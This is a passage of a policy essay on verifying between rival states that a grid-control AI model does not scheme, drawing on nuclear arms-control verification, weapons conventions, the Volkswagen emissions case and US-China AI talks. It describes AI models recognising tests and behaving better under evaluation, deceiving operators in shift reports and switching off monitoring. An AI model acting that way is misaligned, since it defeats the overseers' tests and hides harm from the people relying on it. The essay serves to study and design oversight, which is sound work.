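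More ordinary problems include supplying electricity without letting the power lines carry signals, searching people who leave, and the risk that guards take bribes. Baker and colleagues point out that A already accepts the risk of bribery in its own data centres, though there it chooses who works beside the machines.

B also has reason to hesitate, because if the room is on A's territory, A could leave the agreement and seize the equipment, perhaps with the questions still inside. The two states might therefore begin with a model and questions that they could accept losing, as Anthropic and the UK institute did in their 2024 rehearsal.

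## What arms control teaches, and where the comparison fails

Nuclear states have had a version of A's problem for decades. They have wanted to prove to inspectors that an object is what they say it is without revealing how they made it. Their engineers solved part of the problem, but most of the solutions never became part of a treaty.

### A box that shows only pass or fail

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative. The two states were considering placing plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent IAEA inspection, so that they could not use it in weapons again. Some of it was still in the form of weapon parts, and converting it all before inspection might have taken decades. The parties considered every possible way of measuring the parts without converting them. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project,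 writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that they concluded every method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

They settled on an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Detectors inside a shielded enclosure record the neutrons and gamma rays coming from a container. A computer in the same enclosure then checks whether plutonium is present, whether it contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240 (as weapons plutonium does), and whether its mass is above an agreed minimum. If anyone opens the enclosure, a security circuit shuts the system down.

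The inspector has to trust the device because they can't see the data, and the host has to trust it because a faulty one could leak secrets. Under the plan, the host country would build the device and its security officials would approve it. The IAEA would then be relying on a device made by the country it was inspecting, and Shea called checking that device the agency's most challenging task.

The working group's preferred answer was for the host to build several copies. The IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest. A and B could do the same with computers for a shared test room. Suppose A supplies 20 machines, and B picks five at random to take apart and one of the others to use. A's best strategy would be to doctor three machines, which would give it about an 8 per cent chance of getting a doctored one into use undetected.

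That figure holds only if B would recognise a doctored machine when it took one apart. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, doubt that anyone can do this with modern chips, whose millions of parts are too small for X-ray imaging. They built an information barrier that uses no software and has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each around a centimetre in size. It counts neutrons that arrive within agreed periods and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive signal. In a trial, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The researchers haven't yet worked out how two states would check the detector, the cables and the power supply.

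Nobody could run M on 500 parts, so A and B can keep only the surrounding equipment this simple.

They would also have to agree on what the box should measure. The ratio of two kinds of plutonium is a physical fact, and both sides accepted what it meant. There is no agreed quantity in M's weights or activations that would show M is scheming. Public thresholds have a weakness even for plutonium. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) points out that a host that knows the thresholds also knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass.

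The parties to the Trilateral Initiative made their task easier by choosing to prove less. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four possible levels of ambition. The parties chose the second, accepting secret material without trying to show that it came from a warhead. A and B could likewise agree to verify only that the model in the control rooms is the one that took T, and leave B to judge what T shows.

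By November 2001 the two states were close to a model agreement, and the working group later reported finding no technical obstacle. But both countries had new leaders with other priorities. In Shea's words, they decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Engineers demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but there was still no agreement under which to use it.

### Seven hundred plus three hundred

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston designed a warhead inspection that never records secret information, unlike an information barrier, which records it and then hides it. They published the design in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed the idea from the same branch of cryptography as the proofs for AI models.

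The inspector starts with one warhead it already trusts, perhaps taken from a missile the inspector chose. The host claims a second item is identical. A beam of neutrons is fired at each item, and detectors on the far side record how many get through. The detectors contain a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they need no electronics. The full design uses many detectors, which together form an image, but one is enough to show the principle.

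Suppose a genuine warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to the detector. That number is secret because it would help an expert work out the design. The two sides publicly agree on a total of 1,000 bubbles. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds about 700 bubbles. The warhead adds about 300, and the inspector counts about 1,000. Since the inspector already expected 1,000, they learn nothing about the secret number from the count.

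Even the random variation in the counts could reveal the secret. A count of this kind typically varies by about its square root, so a total of 1,000 varies by about 32. If the host put in exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the other 300 would vary, by about 17, and after enough measurements the inspector could work out the 300 from that smaller variation. The 700 must therefore vary at random too, and it does if the host makes the bubbles with a neutron beam. *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014) says the three researchers worked specifically on keeping information out of the noise.

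Suppose the host presents a fake that lets only 200 neutrons through. With the usual 700 bubbles, the total would be 900, too low to be chance. A dishonest host could hide this by starting with 800 bubbles. To prevent this, the host has to bring two detectors that it says are the same, and the inspector randomly chooses which one goes behind which item.

| | Trusted warhead (adds 300) | Fake (adds 200) |
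|---|---|---|
| Detector with 700 bubbles | 1,000 | 900 |
| Detector with 800 bubbles | 1,100 | 1,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put the 800 behind the fake, which has a 50 per cent chance. With new detectors each time, the host's chance of escaping detection through five rounds is about 3 per cent. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) therefore gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. In the paper's simulations, the method could detect the removal of 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the tungsten in a test object.

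A host that cheats also risks revealing its own secrets. Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes* explains that a wrong total may let the inspector work backwards to the hidden number. An honest host runs a similar risk if the equipment fails. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, gives the example of a beam that never switches on. The inspector would find 700 bubbles, subtract them from 1,000 and learn the secret number. Glaser and Goldston suggest photographing the detectors without developing the film. The host could then check the detectors in private before releasing them, and the inspector could use the photographs to confirm that the host had changed nothing.

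Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's late choice one of the most valuable parts of the design. It works just as well for AI, for example in the random checks of A's logged transcripts.

Comparison with a trusted item is less useful for AI models. Cryptographic fingerprints already show whether two model files are identical, far more easily than neutron measurements can compare warheads. And as Marleau and colleagues point out, matching items prove nothing without a trusted reference, because they could all match an empty container. A state would hardly rely on a dummy to deter its enemies, so a warhead on a missile is probably real and can serve as the reference. If B picked a model from a working control room, it would know that A uses that model, but not whether the model is honest. Nobody has a model known not to scheme that could serve as the reference.

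The stakes of a leak also differ. Steve Fetter, a nuclear-control expert quoted by Scientific American, doubted that two advanced nuclear states needed so much secrecy, because they have little to steal from each other. A thief who copies M's weights can run M the same day, without the construction work that even a complete warhead design would still require.

### What inspectors may see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. Its managed access rules let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows the host to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a given number of buildings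 to inspect instead of seeing them all.

In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

A and B could adopt much of this. A could hide M's architecture while B chose which machines and records to examine. If A refused to show M's activations, it would have to give B other evidence, such as M's answers when its internal representation of being tested is weakened. The agreement should list acceptable substitutes, because "every reasonable effort" is as vague as the European Code's "as appropriate".

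The convention's timetable would not work for AI. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country and then has up to 108 hours to let them in. Five days is a short time to clean up a chemical plant, and inspectors can take soil and air samples around it. But A could replace a two-terabyte model in 20 seconds over a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second, and this would leave no residue to sample. Inspectors may also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. Those checks suit tonnes of chemicals, which would need a lorry, but someone could carry M's weights out on a drive in their pocket.

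B would therefore learn little from a surprise visit unless A had already handed over fingerprints and logs to compare with what the inspectors found. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is also uncertain how well its rules work under pressure.

### Two explosions before a treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but more than a decade later they still hadn't ratified it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* explains that they disagreed about verification, and that specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help settle the dispute by experiment.

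The result was the Joint Verification Experiment. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), Soviet scientists were at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August 1988 to measure an explosion, and American scientists did the same on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Americans wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which measures the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens a buried cable. After the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that the method was effective and unintrusive. The two sides agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

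Harack and colleagues see a similar pattern in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, where new ways of checking missiles widened the range of deals politicians could consider. A and B might likewise benefit from practising before they negotiate. The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 tested file handling and involved no deception. In a more demanding exercise, each state could secretly train one model to deceive people in a particular way, leave a second unchanged, and challenge the other state to tell them apart.

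The state that trained the models would know which ones it had trained to deceive, so the two states could measure how often their methods failed. This would be the nearest AI equivalent of comparing two readings of the same explosion. But a method that catches planted deception might miss deception that arose during ordinary training.

The pace of AI development also makes an agreement harder. About two years passed between the joint explosions and the treaty's entry into force, and the same type of cable could measure an explosion at either date. If OpenAI kept releasing leading models every eight to eleven weeks, it would release about ten in that time. An agreement would need rules for updating the tests, and joint research would have to continue after the signing. American and Chinese researchers are already discussing how to organise such work, for example in *US-China Verification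 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

### When companies own the secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. The 2001 draft included declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations.

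The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the checks would do little to catch or deter cheats, and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had opposed routine visits because they worried that inspectors might learn how a plant made its products, or take a sample of a valuable microbe that a competitor could then grow. Supporters, including the European Union, thought the draft protected such secrets well enough and that imperfect checks were better than none, but the talks collapsed.

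The two American objections, that the checks were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true. The same fermentation tank can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector could learn a lot about a company's methods and still not know whether it had broken the treaty.

AI has more in common with this case than with plutonium. In both, private companies own many of the secrets, a small sample can be enough to reproduce the product, and the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes. A month of testing could teach B a great deal about M's design and still leave B unsure whether M schemes. Any agreement would probably need the support of A's developers as well as its diplomats, and the developers would have reason to object if T exposed their methods but could not establish whether M schemes.

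### The cars that recognised the test

A warhead can't behave differently because someone is inspecting it. M might, and so did Volkswagen's diesel cars.

Regulators used to test emissions mainly in laboratories, with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected these tests, for instance from the standard pattern of speeds, and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them when the car was on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

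Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

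The obvious lesson for B is to check M at work as well as in tests. This is harder for AI than it was for cars. The researchers could measure nitrogen oxides directly, but an omission from a shift report can be detected only by someone who knows what the report should have contained. The cars also polluted on nearly every drive, whereas M might deceive its operators only once a year.

A's grid supplies part of B, so B has its own meters recording the power that crosses the border. If M reported no problems overnight but B's meters showed a sudden drop in power, B could ask A to explain. This check would catch only deception with effects on B's side of the border, but M could not avoid it by behaving well in tests.

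Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software deliberately, so investigators could look for the code and for people who knew about it. If M had learned to recognise tests by itself, there would be no wrongdoing for a search of A's offices to uncover.

### Can imperfect checks be enough?

Arms-control treaties have never depended on catching every violation. British guidance (DESNZ, 2016) describes chemical inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations. The Trilateral Initiative's planners informally assumed that a state would have to take back about 1 per cent of the monitored material before doing so might matter strategically, and they chose their sample sizes on that basis.

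This tolerance makes sense when a small violation brings a small gain. According to Kowitt and colleagues, the United States and Russia reported a combined 2,893 deployed warheads in their last data exchange under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. A dozen hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance.

A simple calculation shows when weak checks can still deter. Suppose A gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if B catches it, and B's chance of catching it is p. Cheating has a negative expected value for A when

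pL > (1 − p)G

If the chance of being caught is only 10 per cent, the loss from being caught must be more than nine times the gain from cheating undetected to deter a host. Repeated checks make detection more likely. A host that cheats every year and faces an independent 10 per cent risk each time has a 65 per cent chance of being caught within ten years.

These conditions seem achievable for the control rooms. A might save money by keeping a model that failed T, but it would risk its electricity trade with B and the trust that other agreements depend on. It would also be trusting its own grid to a model that might work against it. Unlike a hidden warhead, which serves the state that hides it, a scheming model could harm its owner first, so A has reason to want an honest test. Its officials might still hide a bad result to avoid embarrassment or because they thought the test was wrong.

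The conditions are much harder to meet for a model that A uses for cyberattacks or to develop more AI. If A thought that a few months' lead would be decisive, it might accept a high risk of being caught. A small violation can also grow quickly, since a state with one hidden copy of a model can run thousands once it has the chips.

A 1 per cent tolerance would be risky even in the control rooms. One per cent of a year's 1,095 shifts is about 11, and a single bad shift could cut off power to part of B. The threat of lost trade might stop A from faking a test or hiding a failure, but it gives M no reason to behave honestly. If M passes T because it recognises that it is being tested, a larger penalty for cheating would make no difference, since A may have followed every rule.

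## Who would run the tests, and what governments have accepted

Someone has to find out whether M deceives people, even if an agreement can punish A for cheating. Whoever does this would have to write the shifts, read the flagged transcripts and decide whether an omission was a mistake or a lie. A's own AI institute could do it, and so could B's institute, a private auditor, or a body that both states agree to trust.

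| Tester | Competence | Answers to | Who fears spying | Would the other state believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's institute | Knows M best | A's government | B, if it supplies secret questions | B would doubt a pass but believe a failure |
| B's institute | Knows best what B fears | B's government | A, for M and its electricity grid | A would accept a pass but might dispute a failure |
| Private auditor | Often the most practised at scheming tests | Its clients, and the law where it is based | Both | Depends on who chose it and who pays |
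| Joint or neutral body | Would have to recruit experts | All its members | Both, since each other's citizens may be on the staff | Probably, unless one state can block results |

### A's own institute

A's institute would have the easiest access. It could read M's reasoning, compare old checkpoints and question the engineers without giving foreigners access to the weights. But B would wonder whether the institute could publish a result that embarrassed its own government. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have oversight bodies that audit AI safety, but that developers' reports on themselves do not replace outside verification. B would see a report from A's institute as a kind of self-report too.

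In the earlier example of an unsafe model that passes T one time in five, an honestly reported pass lowered B's estimate of the probability that M is unsafe from 50 to 17 per cent. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A's institute would report a failure as a pass, a reported pass lowers the estimate only to 38 per cent.

B has less reason to doubt a reported failure, because A's institute would gain nothing by inventing one. A history of published failures would therefore make the institute's passes more believable. If B concluded from that history that the institute would hide only one failure in ten, a pass would lower B's estimate to 22 per cent.

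Chinese researchers, like American and British ones, already test models for deception. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory measured strategic deception and scheming, among other risks. The lab placed most models in its lowest risk zone for these and some reasoning models in the middle zone. Ji, Chen and colleagues at Peking University built a test called DeceptionBench and trained a model to monitor its own reasoning for signs of deception.

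Fan, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University studied evaluation awareness after a reasoning model unexpectedly recognised some routine safety tests and behaved more safely in them. Their paper, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), reports that models with a simple memory were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and scored 19 per cent higher on safety. American testers worry about the same problem, so China and the United States would at least have a common starting point.

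It may be less clear which Chinese body would speak for the state. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A foreign government would want to know which member had tested a model and which ministry that member answered to.

### Testing between friends

British testers already examine American models before release. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and Apollo Research, which was founded in London, has tested early checkpoints from Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In each case the companies gave the testers access to the models but not the weights.

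B would need more than this. UK AISI can test a company's models only if the company agrees. The United States and Britain are also allies, and the American government has made no claim to Britain about these models that the tests would confirm.

Rivals would also worry that examiners might pass what they learn to their own governments. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. American law lets intelligence agencies compel communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. So neither state could fully rely on the other's examiners to keep its secrets, even if they sincerely promised to.

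A could accuse even an honest examiner of spying whenever it disliked a result. The accusation could sound plausible because testing M and distilling it both involve collecting large numbers of its answers. The two states could keep a sealed log of everything the examiners sent and received, and open it together if A complained. They could then check whether B had collected far more answers than the test required, but not what an examiner had memorised.

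B's institute might also have a motive to find fault. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing institute, published unfavorable results for three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American commerce secretary presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), says CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in international discussions on testing. That is normal for a government agency, but Beijing would discount any failure CAISI reported, although it would find a pass unusually convincing.

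### A network of ten members, without China

Allied institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's joint tests are mainly exercises in how to test models. The first, in 2024, used Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, so the institutes could test the same model without anyone's permission. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a later exercise with AI agents, led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An agent tricked into giving away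 a password is not scheming, so B would learn little about M from this exercise. But it gave officials from different countries practice in running the same agent tests, and A and B would need similar practice.

In July 2026 the network published its first guidance, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). It covers automatically graded tests, mostly of capability. It excludes propensity tests, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. T is a propensity test of an agent, and A and B are most likely to disagree about how to interpret its results, so the guidance leaves out almost everything they would need to settle.

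Some of its advice would still improve T. It recommends that testers define what they want to measure before they start, and check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. When they refine a test over several rounds, they should record each change, the reason for it, and how the results differed. B could ask for this record, which, if honest, would show whether A's engineers had made the instructions gentler after M failed a trial run.

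According to UK AISI, which represents this year's coordinator, members agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems and not just models, but have not settled how. B has the same problem with M, because M's tools and instructions can change how it behaves. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that future guidance will focus particularly on agents. It also describes a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which testers explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material such as dangerous questions.

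If China joined the network, it would gain a say in these methods but no right to inspect American models. Current members have no right to inspect one another's models either.

### Auditors who need the company's cooperation

Private organisations such as Apollo and METR have done much of the early work on scheming tests. They can often hire specialists more easily than governments. But their legal duties come mostly from contracts, and the developer usually decides what they may see and publish.

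*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* summarises a broader criticism by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour, that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that their staff are closely connected to the companies' staff. Even a trustworthy warning achieves little if nobody is required to act on it.

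One reader of Alfour's essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, replied that expertise is rare, so some staff will inevitably move between companies and evaluators. The reader found Alfour's argument that evaluators fear losing access if they speak out more convincing. That fear would matter most to B, because it could keep an auditor quiet even if their judgement was sound.

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking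 out.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right. Either way, OpenAI decided what its employees could tell an outside evaluator and judged for itself whether they had gone too far. Other employees may now be more careful with METR, even if OpenAI acted fairly. If A and B used a private auditor, they should agree in advance which employees it may question and what those employees may disclose. An outside panel could review any punishment.

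*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by AVERI and others, proposes a more demanding kind of audit, in which outsiders check a developer's safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, similar to the best current practice. The highest is continuous and meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it suitable for a treaty.

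B would need a certificate at the highest level from a rival, but might accept a lower level from an ally. An auditor could probably provide the highest level only with equipment such as network taps and tamper-resistant enclosures, much of which is not ready.

More access will not necessarily produce better evidence. Apollo, for example, had two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 to test but declined to draw a conclusion about the model's alignment. Key AI companies had already committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations when Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discussed how to make the results useful.

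B could avoid some of this trouble by giving the auditor a precise claim to check, for instance that M omits something important from fewer than one shift report in 1,000. Before testing, the auditor would state which findings would count against the claim. The auditor would also need the right to report that the test was inconclusive, and A would have to publish that verdict in full.

If A hires and pays the auditor one year at a time, the auditor has a reason to avoid failing M. A and B could instead each pay half the auditor's fees for several years in advance, and B could choose the auditor from a list that A has checked for security risks.

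Developers could also test one another's models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's publicly available models. Both companies are in the same country, though, and two rival states would find it harder to agree to tests of secret models.

### A body that belongs to neither state

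*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to assure governments that nobody is secretly training unsafe or insecure advanced models. Such a body could also run scheming tests. A would be more willing to admit its testers than those from B's institute, and B would find its results easier to believe than results from A's institute.

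It would have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. Many of those experts are American or Chinese, and each state would distrust staff who were citizens of the other. The IAEA lets states reject individual inspectors, and a similar rule might ease that distrust. But if A could reject anyone, it could keep out the people most likely to catch M.

The body's voting rules would matter as much as its staff. If it could publish only what both states approved, A could block publication of a failed test. If a majority could decide, A might refuse to join, because other countries could outvote it on a matter of national security. The body could instead publish the agreed facts, such as the number of flagged shifts, and let each state's experts add their own interpretation. Other governments could then see whether the states disagreed about the facts or their interpretation.

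A and B could start with something smaller, such as a joint team for a single test. If each side wrote 200 of the 400 shifts, A's engineers might have trained M on A's half, so B should count only its own 200. If M had no failures in those 200, B could be 95 per cent confident that M's failure rate was below about 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.75 per cent for all 400. This assumes M didn't recognise the shifts as tests. B would do better to write all 400 itself and let A's experts help review the flagged transcripts.

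A third country could supply the testers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has already tested a Google model with secret questions, without receiving its weights. Both states would still have to believe that Singapore's testers could resist pressure and keep out foreign spies.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about some of these problems, but not to check each other's models. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House expected the dialogue to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two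 sides did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the plans for November included sharing testing methods through the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

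Sharing methods would help make tests sound. An American team could tell a Chinese team how it makes simulated offices look real without either revealing a model. But sharing methods would not help B find out whether A had used them honestly.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It mentions no agreement on testing models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so any guardrails are probably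 narrow and bilateral. It is unclear how far officials got with the planned exchange on testing.

The incident channel also needs more detail. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the meeting that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Even a good channel would carry only what each side chose to report. If M switched off a monitoring program in a real control room, A could use the channel to warn B, but B could not use it to discover an incident that A had hidden.

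Neither China nor the United States has publicly agreed to let the other test its unreleased models, inspect its data centres or check its test results. Both have recently made some kinds of access harder. China now requires exporters to register transfers of certain AI technologies in advance while it finalises new controls on them, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to AsiaOne, the new American restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. If A and B were these two states and wanted to rerun a test on American chips in a neutral country, they might need an exemption from both sets of rules.

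At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges as a realistic next step, China Daily reports. He thought they could improve safety without binding limits on either side. One possible subject was how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed starting by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and adding more over time.

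James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet. He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of data that negotiators would need. The objection is strong for scheming, because nobody yet knows how often a model that passed its tests deceives people in real work. Technical exchanges could help produce that data.

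### Three approaches in a joint paper

American, Chinese and other researchers have started to work out what the two governments could verify if they wanted to. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper in which Shih and colleagues examine how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

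For A and B, oversight could mean auditors who read M's transcripts and question its engineers. Proof could mean mathematical evidence that M's weights produced those transcripts. Infrastructure could include taps, sensors and trusted computers around the machines that run M. It would mainly be up to the auditors to judge whether T was a good test. They could study a transcript for weeks without noticing that it came from another model, but a proof would rule out that substitution.

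Shih and colleagues stress that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others. They say that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with authorities and companies. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but an official could use it to propose a small first check without seeming to adopt the other side's plan.

### Models that anyone can download

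B needs much less help if A publishes M's weights, as many Chinese developers do with strong models. For its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models, CAISI downloaded the weights, so it did not need to travel to China or get the company's cooperation.

With its own copy, B could use every kind of access discussed so far without showing A its questions. Because B would run the test itself, it would also know that the test was run honestly and that nobody had left out a bad result. The remaining doubts would be whether T was sound and whether A's control rooms used the published version.

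These tests can cover models close to the best available. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. Only some of those Chinese models are open, but none of the strongest American models are, so the United States can examine more of China's best models this way than China can of America's.

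A would be unlikely to publish M just to reassure B, because every other state, company and criminal could also download it and look for ways to trick it into switching off part of the grid. But if A already used an open model in its control rooms, it could give B the model's instructions and tools with little extra risk to the weights. B could then test almost the same system at home, and A would need to prove only that the control rooms ran the same files. If A had trained the model further for work on the grid, it would have to share that version too, or B would be testing only the earlier one.
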